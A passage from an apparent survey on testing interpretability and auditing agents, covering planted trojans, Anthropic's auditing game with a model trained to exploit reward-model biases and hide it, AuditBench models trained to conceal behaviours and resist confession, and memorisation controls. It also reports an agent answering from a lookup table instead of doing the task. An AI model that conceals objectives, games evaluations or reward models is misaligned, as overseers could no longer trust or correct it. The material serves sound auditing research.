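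Another approach is to keep the task simple and change how the network performs it. *The Shape of a Program* (2026) takes automatically generated RASP programs and rewrites half of them with extra structure that never changes the output. It uses them to test systems that reconstruct a program from a record of its execution, but the same technique would suit interpretability agents. If two networks give identical answers by different mechanisms, an agent can't tell from the examples which one it has. The rewriting would need care, because Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations and could remove the extra structure during compilation.

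The running fraction could also be computed another way. Tracr has a built-in counting operation, in which a head attends to the tokens being counted and to the start marker. If there are $w$ tokens to count, the marker receives a weight of $1/(1+w)$, and an MLP layer converts this into $w$. A program could restrict attention to earlier tokens, use this operation to count the "x" tokens so far, and divide by the position in a further MLP layer. The outputs would be the same, but the head would attend mostly to "x" tokens, so the description that earned half marks for the original network would be correct for this one.

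A benchmark could give each agent both versions and award full marks only for explaining both correctly. An attentive agent would notice that the component lists differ, but to work out what each component does, it would have to look at the attention weights or run an experiment that separates the two mechanisms. Such pairs resemble Zhang and Li's reversed data, except that here the network changes while its behaviour stays the same.

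### From small programs to language models

These networks differ from a language model even when their answers are kept secret. Each one performs a single task with a handful of components, whereas GPT-2 small uses the same heads for IOI, acronyms and much else. Gupta and colleagues regard InterpBench as a worst-case check, since a method that fails on such simple networks is unlikely to succeed on large ones. But a good score doesn't imply that a method will succeed on large networks. An agent may do well because RASP programs consist of discrete steps with obvious names, and a trained model's computation may not divide into such steps. RASP also has no natural way to express a component that makes one word slightly more probable and another slightly less, which is much of what the heads in the IOI circuit do.

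*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* presents a method for testing whether ordinary training produces simple programs at all, which it describes as an open question. The method rewrites a trained transformer as an equivalent RASP program, then uses causal interventions to look for a small part that is sufficient on its own. If many trained networks contain such programs, success on compiled transformers would be better evidence about naturally trained ones. So far, the only evidence that agents' skills carry over from this benchmark is the same researchers' case study of a ten-component arithmetic circuit.

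Another way to narrow the gap is to put a known program inside a real language model. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pretrained model to reproduce the internal states of a compiled transformer, layer by layer. An agent would have to find and explain the planted algorithm among everything else the model does. The benchmark's makers would first need to confirm that the model uses the planted mechanism, since Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting network shows that a model can give the right answers after its mechanism has changed.

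## Do models with planted trojans or hidden behaviours make a fair test?

Researchers can plant a behaviour instead of a mechanism. They decide what a network should do in certain circumstances, train it until it does so, and then test whether an interpretability tool or agent can find what they added. They know the right answer because they chose it, and the network can be as large and untidy as any other trained model.

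The oldest kind of planted behaviour is the trojan, which occurs only when the input contains a particular trigger. A trojaned model otherwise works almost normally, so an ordinary test set won't expose the trojan unless it contains the trigger. Security researchers study trojans as attacks, while interpretability researchers use them as convenient stand-ins for the unknown bugs they hope their tools will find.

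### Forks and cicadas

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. One makes the network mistake pictures containing a fork for cicadas. To plant it, they used an object detector to find some training images that contained a fork, changed their labels to "cicada", and trained the network on the altered data for two more passes. The other trojans differ in the kind of trigger.

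| Trigger | Example | Change to the training images | How often the trojan works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji turns any image into a bullfrog | A small picture pasted into 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | The texture of elephant skin turns any image into ice cream | 1 in 3,000 redrawn in the style | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork turns any image into a cicada | About 1 in 1,500 relabelled | 31–43% |

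Casper and colleagues drew the target classes at random, which is a good defence against informed guessing, since nothing about cicadas suggests forks.

The study tested tools rather than agents. Each tool generated pictures meant to make the network give a particular answer, such as "cicada". People looked at the ten best pictures and picked the trigger from a list of eight. The study surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each of nine tools and 100 for a combination of them. People averaged no more than 50% correct with any single tool, compared with 12.5% for random guessing, and no tool helped much with the style triggers.

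The people in the survey had probably never heard of the paper, but a language model given the same task might have been trained on it, including the table that lists all 12 triggers. Casper and colleagues also warn that trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs, because training a trojan into a model tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response.

### Four secret triggers

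The same network contained four more natural-feature trojans, whose triggers the researchers kept secret for a competition. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report the guesses from the five entries in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. Entrants could use any method.

| Secret trigger | Class it produces | How often it works | Entries that found it | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
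| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24% | 5 of 5 | None |
| Carrot | Drum | 32% | 3 of 5 | Barrel, basket |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 18% | 4 of 5 | White dog |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40% | 3 of 5 | Boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

Two entries found all four unpublished trojans. This is better evidence of discovery than a score on the 12 published ones, because the entrants couldn't look up the answers and had to identify each trojan themselves rather than choose from eight options.

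However, all eight natural-feature triggers, four published and four secret, are among the 80 object categories of COCO, a standard dataset for training object detectors. An entrant who noticed that the published ones were all COCO categories could have considerably shortened the list of candidates for the secret ones.

Scoring against a planted answer key gives no credit for true findings that the researchers didn't plant. "Boxing gloves", for example, is a wrong guess about what they planted, but it may well be a correct observation about the network, which had probably learned from ordinary photographs that boxing gloves go with punching bags.

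Both entries that found all four triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean one. One ranked concepts by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to them than an ordinary ImageNet model was. This was a sensible method for the competition, but someone looking for a natural bug seldom has a copy of the network without it.

The competition report revealed the four triggers in April 2024, so a backbone model trained since then may have learned them along with the original 12.

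### The auditing game

Researchers have since planted subtler behaviours in language models. In early 2025, Anthropic gave four teams of people a model with a hidden objective and asked them to work out what was wrong with it. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so.

Later that year, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and described the training, which has three stages:

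1. They trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or recipes that include chocolate.
2. They sampled several answers to each of many ordinary prompts, counted how many of the biases each answer exploited, and trained the model to prefer the answers that exploited the most.
3. They had Claude interrogate the model and trained it to prefer answers that gave nothing away. This fits the objective, because one of the invented biases is a strong dislike of answers that admit to flaws caused by training.

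The second stage left out five of the biases. The finished model exploited those too, although it had only been trained on descriptions of them. This is a useful check on the answer key, since a model that had merely learned 46 separate habits would not be expected to exploit the other five.

Three of the four teams in the original game uncovered the objective. Anyone who has seen the answer can't play again, and recruiting enough experts to compare tools is hard, so in July 2025 Anthropic had an agent play instead. The agent could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools.

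An agent working alone found the hidden goal in 13% of runs under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. The success rate rose to 42% when an outer agent collected the findings of many runs and continued from there. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), a set of reading-group notes on the work, gives 44% as the best result for any set of tools. According to the notes, the agent did far worse when its interpretability tools drew on all three of the target's training datasets, and it seemed to need either interpretability tools or a way to search the training data to succeed at all.

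Boyer also gives the number of pooled reports as ten. If each report has a 13% chance of containing the answer, at least one of the ten should contain it $1-0.87^{10}\approx 75\%$ of the time. The outer agent succeeded much less often than that, so in many runs it was probably given the right answer but didn't identify it as correct.

The search tool makes this test different from those in earlier sections because an agent can find the target model's objective without understanding the network. The model learned the objective from documents that describe it, and an agent that finds those documents can read the answer. This is a good way to audit a model if its developer has kept the data.

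### Had the agent read about the game?

The objective became public in March 2025, four months before Anthropic announced the agent. The announcement doesn't name the agent's backbone model or give a training cutoff. If the backbone was one of the Claude 4 models released that May, its training data ran to March 2025 and may or may not have included the paper. An earlier model could not have learned the answer from the published paper.

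The agent won only 13% of the time, which suggests that it wasn't simply reciting. If it had recognised the game, it would have known the answer at the start and should have won much more often. The agent gave no sign of recognising the game, but Claude Opus 4.1 gave no sign of recognising the IOI task during its analyses either, and it could list the circuit on request. Asking the backbone model directly about the game would have been more informative.

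Anthropic acknowledges another kind of contamination. It developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, so its choices of prompts and tools could have been fitted to this one target. It took precautions but says the results may still be unrepresentative.

Contamination is clearly possible for later agents, because the replication's model and training data, including the original invented documents, have been public since 12 December 2025. The target model learned its objective from these documents, and a backbone model trained on them would learn the answer too.

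People still use the game. In 2026, researchers writing in Transformer Circuits Thread ran an auditing agent on the original model and found that it discovered the root cause more often with their new interpretability tool than without it. This kind of comparison is more trustworthy than either score alone, because the agent has the same memory with and without the tool. It can still mislead, since a tool that reveals a hint of the objective could also remind the agent of the paper.

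### AuditBench

Testing tools on one target model can't establish which of them work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and another leans towards Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

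Every behaviour was planted in two ways, each time starting from Llama 3.3 70B. Transcript distillation trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning used 40,000 invented documents about researchers who had observed the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4. A model trained on these documents shows the behaviour when its instructions identify it as PRISM-4.

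Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would make the test too easy. On held-out prompts, Sheshadri and colleagues got confessions about 9% of the time from models trained on transcripts and 51% from models trained on documents. They therefore trained the models not to confess, using two methods. One was supervised fine-tuning on interrogations with the admissions edited out. The other, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it reduced the confession rates to about 1% and 2% respectively. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of training against confession gives four versions of each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 models.

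The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025. The agent investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then lists ten predictions. A judge model counts the run as a success if any of the ten matches the planted behaviour. Each of the 13 tool configurations gets 896 runs, 16 on every target model.

By default, the agent can only chat with the target and write its system prompt. The other configurations each add a tool.

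| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (the default agent) | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the target raw text to continue, outside any conversation. User sampling has the target write the *user's* next message. Prefilling forces its reply to begin with chosen words. None of the three looks inside the network. The agent made poor use of them on its own, so they worked well only when a helper model wrote a batch of 20 or 100 varied inputs. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.

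Tools that read or change the target's activations helped much less. Sheshadri and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models trained with documents and supervised fine-tuning. They made almost no difference on models trained with transcripts and supervised fine-tuning, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on the two groups trained with KTO. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

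One of the exceptions was scepticism about AI regulation, a behaviour that appears only when someone brings up specific legislation. On the version trained with documents and supervised fine-tuning, the default agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders, it succeeded in 8 runs, because features for AI governance and regulation were active on unrelated prompts and gave the agent a topic to ask about. Activation oracles raised the number to 14, but text completion with the helper model did better still, at 15.

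The best tools seem to work by recovering the target's training data. Text completion reached 87% and 83% on the two groups of models trained on documents, which had learned to produce that kind of text. Its gains were much smaller on models trained on transcripts, and largely disappeared with KTO. User sampling exposed the model that favours Anthropic because the model, when asked to write a user's message, invented users who worked at Anthropic. A behaviour that emerged from data spread across a model's main training might not leave such a clear trace. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly think their own models may be unrealistically easy to audit.

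### Fourteen answers and ten guesses

The paper lists the 14 behaviours, and the models, training data and code are public. File names on Hugging Face, where the models are hosted, end in phrases like "animal_welfare" and "hardcode_test_cases", so an agent with access to the original files could identify the behaviour without running the model. Newer backbone models may know all 14 behaviours. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out five months before the benchmark, so it can't have learned the list from it, but Anthropic's July 2025 work already included some of the behaviours, such as self-promotion and hard-coded test cases.

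Knowing the list would be worth a great deal. Each behaviour accounts for four of the 56 models, so every behaviour on an agent's list of ten is worth $1/14\approx 7.1$ percentage points even if the agent never looks at the target. An agent that had memorised the answers could write down any ten and score

$$\frac{10}{14}\approx 71\%$$

which beats the best tool by 13 points. With a few questions to the target to rule out the remaining four, it could do better still.

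An agent with no memory of AuditBench can also guess. Suppose it submitted the same ten common misbehaviours every time: flattery, agreeing with users who are wrong, emotional manipulation, made-up citations, cheating on coding tests, and five others. If the judge accepted the five named here, the agent would score $5/14\approx 36\%$, the same as the default agent that talked to the target for 25,000 tokens.

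The default agent's score depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over tools, it ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group (models trained with documents and supervised fine-tuning) to 22.2% on the hardest (models trained with transcripts and KTO). Every group contains the same 14 behaviours, so an agent guessing blindly from a fixed list would score the same on all of them.

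This also gives a rough idea of how much guessing could contribute. If looking at the target never made the agent's list worse, a list the same agent wrote without looking could score no more than about 22%. But looking sometimes makes the list worse. The default agent found the behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, while an agent that also had Petri's transcripts found it in only 37, because it had used its questions on ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. A blind list could therefore conceivably score above 22%, and its score would have to be measured.

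None of the 13 configurations gives a no-experiment baseline, because even the default agent can talk to the target. Sheshadri and colleagues already have a simplified test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a tool's output once and makes ten predictions. Running the same prompt with the output left blank would be an easy way to get the baseline for every behaviour.

Counting any correct prediction out of ten also means that the agent never has to choose among them, and the other nine can be false accusations without lowering its score. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent had to pick out the models trained to sabotage Anthropic from a group of five. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. The test was small and the saboteurs had no training in concealment,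 but an auditor who flagged every model would have failed.

How a behaviour is planted can leak it to the agent in other ways. In its July 2025 work, Anthropic also tested agents on ten "quirky" models whose behaviours came from written instructions in the system prompt rather than training. Boyer notes that one of the agents sometimes used those instructions to uncover the behaviour.

### Is the planted behaviour there?

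The answer key for a planted trojan is only correct if the training successfully planted it. Casper and colleagues measured and reported how often each trojan fires. The natural-feature trojans fail more often than they succeed, but they can still be found. Four of the five entries found the chair trojan, which works only 18% of the time.

Sheshadri and colleagues checked their models by writing 50 scenarios to bring out each behaviour and having a judge model score the replies. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. This is a fairly weak test, since a model could pass it and still behave normally in most of the scenarios.

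Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. To test a new auditing method, they used the smaller AuditBench models, which Sheshadri and colleagues had made from Qwen3-14B with transcripts and KTO. Their preregistered criteria required a model to show its behaviour clearly compared with the original Qwen. They kept models for seven of the 14 behaviours, including animal welfare, invented citations and scepticism about AI regulation. The Llama models behind the main AuditBench results were not part of this selection and may be better, but the result is still a good reason to run such a check before using any AuditBench model.

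Contamination gives an agent a larger advantage when a behaviour is planted too weakly. If a model hardly ever flatters anyone, an agent that examines it carefully will probably leave flattery off its list and lose the mark, while an agent that recites the 14 behaviours, or guesses flattery out of habit, will still get the mark.

Kane and colleagues' own method could help benchmark makers to detect behaviours that prompts fail to bring out. They train the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but update only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should pick it up again quickly, while a model without it should need more parameters or more steps. With $e$ for the score that a judge model gives to the behaviour after $t$ steps, they measure

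$$R=\frac{e(M_{t,p})}{e(M_{t,1})}$$

where $M_{t,p}$ is the model with a fraction $p$ trained and $M_{t,1}$ the model with everything trained. An $R$ near 1 means that the small update was almost as good as the full one.

The first test used five purpose-built models, each with a behaviour that appears only when the system prompt says that nobody is reviewing the replies. Ten standard attacks, with 100 replies from each, did not distinguish these models from five controls, but updating 5% of the parameters did so for all five behaviours. The method also worked on behaviours nobody had planted. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes pretends to have run code, and with 5% of its parameters updated, its $R$ for that behaviour was 0.64. Its $R$ was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had failed to provoke.

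On the seven AuditBench models, the researchers used examples that were related to the planted behaviour without matching it, and the method still separated each model from the original Qwen. But these seven were the ones that already showed their behaviour clearly, so we don't yet know how well the method works on the doubtful ones. The method also needs examples of a specific suspected behaviour, which a benchmark's maker has but an agent starting from nothing lacks unless it first works out what to suspect.

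### Knowing what a model does

The known answer in all of these tests is a behaviour. Casper and colleagues know that a fork makes their network answer "cicada", but they don't know which units detect the fork or how the signal reaches the output. Looking for such units also didn't help much, since pictures of what individual internal neurons respond to were less useful to people than pictures generated directly from the "cicada" output.

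The AuditBench answer key has the same limit. Two models trained to flatter, one on transcripts and one on documents, have the same entry in the key, although models trained on documents are much easier to audit and may well produce the behaviour through different internal mechanisms. An agent gets full marks for "this model flatters the user" in both cases. It can find this out by talking to the model, and on average, agents that only talked to the model did about as well as agents that also had interpretability tools.

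Testing agents on models with planted behaviours is reasonable if the purpose is to find out whether a model is safe to release. An auditor who discovers a secret loyalty has succeeded, even without explaining how the network implements it. But such tests are a poor substitute for the circuit benchmarks, where the agent has to explain what a component does. When those benchmarks use a compiled transformer, the correct explanation comes from the program it was compiled from.

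The replication of the auditing game shows why a test of mechanism would be hard to score. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues couldn't get the finished model to reveal its objective by prompting, so they used a sparse autoencoder and found a feature, number 30277, that is active where the model exploits a bias, such as when it recommends a film or adds needless decimal places. The feature is also active on the documents that taught the model about the biases. In the original Llama, it responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text. It may be part of how the model recognises an opportunity to exploit a bias, or it may only accompany another feature that is. An agent that reported it as the mechanism could be right, but the researchers' answer key can't confirm this because they planted the objective, not the feature.

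## Which controls separate discovery from recall?

Planting an answer gives researchers a reliable answer key, but the key seldom stays secret for long. Nearly all the circuits, programs, feature numbers and hidden behaviours described so far are now online, so a benchmark that uses them needs a way to estimate how much of an agent's score came from memory. Most of the available controls come from researchers who test agents in other sciences and face the same problem.

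### Taking the experiments away

The simplest control is to ask the backbone model the same questions without letting it run code. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this for astrophysics. Its agents receive a published paper with the key numbers masked, along with the paper's data and tools for running code, and must reproduce the results. One task is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions (the answer is 864,268). Ye and colleagues also removed the code tools and had each model submit its best guess for every task. Each of the seven models got less than 9% right.

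Such a baseline shows how much the experiments could have added, and how much they did add. Suppose an agent explains 80% of a benchmark's components correctly with experiments, and the same backbone model explains 60% correctly without them. The agent's share of the possible gain is

$$\frac{0.80-0.60}{1-0.60}=50\%$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to four of the astrophysics results.

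| Backbone model | With code | Without code | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 22% | 5.0% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 8.1% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 1.8% | 16% |
| o3 | 16% | 8.3% | 8% |

Even a rate below 9% matters, because o3 scored only 16% with its tools, and answers it could have given without them might account for half its score. GPT-5 scored two points more than o3 but gained about twice as much from running code. The scores have errors of two or three points, so the smaller differences in the last column mean little.

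Ye and colleagues don't think leakage is a concern in their setup, but they warn that the rate is "not a strict upper bound" on contamination. It could be too low because a model that can't produce a number on request may still recognise it when its code prints something close, and use that as a cue to stop. A model may also have memorised the paper's method but not its results. The rate could instead be too high, because some correct guesses may not come from memory.

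Guessing would matter much more on a circuit benchmark, because "this head copies the name" is far easier to guess than 864,268. The baseline can't separate recall from informed guessing, but the formula removes both. In AgenticInterpBench, for example, a rule that labels every MLP layer a mapper and every head an aggregator gets 64% of the tags right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets 79%, which is about 42% of the possible gain over that rule, and Qwen3-Coder gets 67%, which is about 9%. The backbone models' own guesses might beat the rule, which would make both shares smaller.

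A fair baseline should keep the agent's usual instructions, component list and example sentences, and remove only the experimental results. It should also require an answer, because a baseline full of refusals would make the experiments look more useful than they were. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, declined to name any heads in the Entity Tracking circuit when it was allowed not to speculate.

### Asking for each answer separately

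How to interpret a 50% gain depends on which answers the model already knew. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* audits this prior knowledge for 118 published formulas from six fields.

The audit prompt names the quantity to predict and lists the input variables with their units and typical ranges. It contains no data, citation or text from a paper. The model gets five attempts to write the standard relationship as a short Python function. A judge model compares the variables, exponents and number of terms in each attempt with those in the published formula, but ignores the values of fitted constants. If at least three of the five attempts match, the formula counts as recalled.

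On average, the fourteen models recalled 32% of the formulas. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44%, and GPT-6 recalled 34%. Eleven formulas, including the Beer–Lambert law of light absorption, were recalled by every model, and 46 were recalled by none. The researchers also ran the audit on textbook physics formulas, which models should recall easily if the audit is sound. Ten OpenAI models recalled 59% of those, compared with 28% of the formulas in the new benchmark.

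The threshold of three in five misses weaker memories. If a model can produce a formula in 30% of attempts, the chance that it passes is only

$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2+5(0.3)^4(0.7)+(0.3)^5\approx 16\%$$

so the audit would usually classify that formula as unrecalled, even though the model might well remember it at some point in a long run. The audit can also make the opposite mistake, because someone who understands the variables can sometimes derive the formula. This second problem is smaller for circuits if the audit asks for head numbers, which no one can derive.

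Suppose the 80% and 60% in the earlier example come from a benchmark with 100 components, and the backbone model recalls 60 of them in an audit. The split matters because two agents built on this model could reach the same total in very different ways.

| Correct answers | 60 recalled components | 40 unrecalled components | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experiments | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Agent A, with experiments | 60 | 20 | 80 |
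| Agent B, with experiments | 44 | 36 | 80 |
| Agent A's share of possible gain | 100% | 9% | 50% |
| Agent B's share of possible gain | 11% | 82% | 50% |

The model gets only 42 of the 60 recalled components right without experiments because the agent's prompt gives weaker memory cues than the audit does. Agent A improved almost entirely on components the model already knew, so its experiments may have mainly prompted recall. Agent B improved mostly on components the model did not already know, so only its result is good evidence of discovery. The overall figure of 50% does not show this difference.

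This split needs enough items that the model can recall and enough that it can't. Claude Opus 4.1 put 16 of the 18 IOI heads in the right role from memory, and the two it missed share a role, so IOI alone can't show what Claude discovers when it has nothing to recall. A researcher would have to pool several circuits and audit each one.

### Adding something that nobody has published

The study of scientific laws also altered the formulas. For each problem, the researchers built a simulator that follows a "parallel" law, a published formula with a new structure added. For instance, a law for the strength of earthquake shaking gained a term for the energy that the ground absorbs over distance. The agent starts with no data, chooses what to measure and must work out the whole law. It gets half marks for finding only the published part and full marks for finding the whole law.

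Agents found at least the published part 92% of the time on formulas that all fourteen models recalled, and 61% of the time on formulas that none recalled. But they found the complete law only 12–13% of the time, whether all, some or none of the models recalled the formula. On the Beer–Lambert problem, all fourteen models found the published part and none found the rest. Memory therefore helped agents find the published part, which was worth half the marks, but apparently not the rest of the law.

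Prior knowledge could still help a model find these new terms. The researchers chose physically plausible additions, and a term for absorbed energy is a familiar correction in seismology, so a model that has learned it might try it without much evidence. GPT-6 did best, recovering 42% of the complete laws overall and 39% of those whose published part no model had recalled.

Another set of tasks used real data and asked agents for a formula that predicts better than the published one. Agents beat the published formula on 12% of the problems that every model recalled and on 36% of those that no model recalled. Agents may have settled for the formulas they knew, but those formulas may also be famous because they are hard to improve.

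The altered networks proposed earlier, with swapped heads or missing name movers, would be the equivalent control for circuits. The benchmark should report scores on the altered part separately, because an agent could still earn most of the marks by reciting what it remembers about the unaltered parts.

### Recognising the paper

A quicker check is to ask an agent to identify the study behind its task. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) removed identifying details from the code and data of 54 papers and asked two agents for each paper's title, authors, journal and year. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got all four right for 6 of the 54 papers (11.1%). Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, did so for none. Claude Code nonetheless reproduced 93% of the individual results, so recognising the papers can't explain most of its success.

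Requiring all four details is strict, and Claude Code gave the right title for ten papers. A model can also know a finding without knowing where it came from. GPT-5 attributed the IOI circuit to the wrong organisation but gave the right role for six of the circuit's heads, so it might have failed this test. Conversely, a model may recognise a paper from its variable names but remember none of its numbers.

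Alizadeh and colleagues then tested more directly how having the answer affects an agent. Ten of their 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right response was to report this. Claude Code and Codex always did so when they had only the anonymised materials. When the researchers added the original paper, accuracy on these tasks fell to 63% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex, because the agents tended to copy the published number. A memorised paper might have the same effect. A circuit benchmark could test for this by including a few components whose experiments return no data, then counting how often the agent still submits a confident explanation.

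### Reading the transcripts

An agent's transcript sometimes shows signs of recall. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents rebuild three biological AI tools offline, given either the tool's paper or only its abstract. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then searched the transcripts for details of the original tool that the supplied materials did not contain. It found clear evidence of recall in 7 of the 72 runs and suggestive evidence in another 17.

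All seven clear cases involved ProteinMPNN, a protein-design tool. One would expect the most recall there, because its code is public and it is the oldest of the tools whose dates the study gives. But the judge also flagged three runs on a tool whose code has never been public. All three used Qwen3.8 as the backbone model and included the full paper. The judge may have mistaken information from the paper for recall, though the model could also have read about the tool elsewhere.

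As a second check, Muthupandiyan and colleagues measured the share of each agent's code that matched the original in stretches of at least 25 tokens. The highest average was 6.3%, for Claude Opus 5 rebuilding ProteinMPNN from the abstract. The judge flagged five of Qwen3.8's six ProteinMPNN runs, even though at most 0.2% of its code matched on average. A model can remember a design and write it in new code, which only the judge might notice.

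Both memorisation checks missed the most blatant shortcut. On the hardest tool, GPT-5.6 Sol returned known protein structures from a lookup table instead of training a model to generate new ones, and it scored about as well as the original tool. The researchers discovered this by comparing its output with a database of known structures. Memorisation checks can at best detect recall, so they can miss other ways that agents avoid the work.

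For circuits, the clearest sign of recall in a transcript would be a correct head number that the agent mentions before it appears in the prompt or an experiment's results, such as 7.9 or 10.7 when the agent is studying head 9.9. Repeating a published mistake is also evidence of recall. A model that gives the TransformerLens notebook's wrong induction head, 5.0, has probably learned from that notebook. Neither of the printed recall replies includes 5.0.

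A clean transcript proves very little, because an agent can know a circuit without mentioning it, as Claude did with IOI.

### Targets newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a paper that came out after its training data ended, so Alizadeh and colleagues compared accuracy on papers from before and after each agent's cutoff. Claude Code reproduced 93.3% of the results in the earlier papers and 96.2% of those in the later ones, while Codex reproduced 62.9% and 62.5%. Dating the papers by their preprints gave a similar pattern. If the agents had relied mainly on memory, accuracy should have dropped after the cutoff, unless the newer papers happened to be easier.

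There are too few published circuits for a comparison like that, but *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* tested its agent on one recent circuit, which Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, uses to complete sums of the form "A+B+C=". Siddarth Mamidanna and colleagues had described the overall mechanism in 2025. Most of the computation happens at the last token, after attention heads have moved the three numbers there.

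That paper did not give a role for every component, so the researchers worked out ten reference roles through their own interventions, using 99 sums that the model answers correctly. For example, head 16.21 attends almost entirely to the first number, and silencing it at the last token cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 19%. Its reference role is therefore to carry the first number to the last token. The researchers also kept four late components that look important under the logit lens but make almost no difference when removed. An agent that relied on the lens alone would wrongly treat them as important.

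Three people rated each of the agent's descriptions, and the majority decided.

| Backbone model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini often treated a logit-lens signal as proof that a component mattered. It had been the best of these models at identifying the tasks of the small purpose-built circuits, so its scores on them predicted its performance here poorly.

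The claim that the models had not seen the circuit rests on a footnote, which states that the 2025 paper appeared after the reported cutoffs of the three proprietary models but gives no dates. That order makes leakage less likely, but the exact dates matter because all three models came out in 2026. A developer's "knowledge cutoff" may be the date up to which the model's knowledge is reliable, even if the training data runs later, and later stages of training can add newer text. The circuit may also have become public months before the conference, in a preprint or talk. Anyone using this control should report the models' cutoffs and the date the circuit first became public, and ideally ask the models about the paper as well.

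Even with a safe gap between the dates, a new paper can describe a familiar mechanism. Heads that move a word to the last position appear in most of the published circuits, backup heads have been known since the IOI paper, and other researchers had already studied how language models do arithmetic. An informed guesser could therefore describe five of the ten components as moving a number to the end of the prompt. But the guesser would not know which number each head moves, which heads are only backups, or which late components do nothing.

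Claude's work on head 16.1 is more convincing evidence of discovery than the training cutoff. Claude first proposed that the head was a main carrier of the third number. It removed the head, saw no loss of accuracy and rejected the idea. It then proposed that 16.1 was a backup, removed it together with the two stronger carriers of the third number, and found that accuracy fell further. The 2025 paper had not assigned these roles, so Claude could not have recited this answer from it.

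The case study covers only ten components and includes no run without experiments. The answer key comes from the same kinds of intervention that the agent uses, so if those methods mislead, both may be wrong. The researchers published all ten roles in June 2026, so the circuit is no longer new to models trained on later text.

### Looking for the answers in the training data

Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data, but they can use statistical detectors to try to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular dataset. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three detectors on 25 open models. The detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%), compared with about half expected from random guessing.

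The best of the three, LLM Dataset Inference, checks whether a model predicts the suspect texts better than similar texts it was not trained on. It worked fairly well when the two sets matched closely but gave false positives when they differed slightly. For example, it wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 had trained on two benchmarks. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a second model to write the comparison texts. When that model was trained on 2,000 documents, its imitations were unconvincing and the detector was right in only 12 of 32 cases, compared with 23 when it was trained on nearly all the data. CoDeC measures whether examples from the same dataset make a text easier or harder for the model to predict. In the first experiment, it flagged every dataset, including those the model had not trained on.

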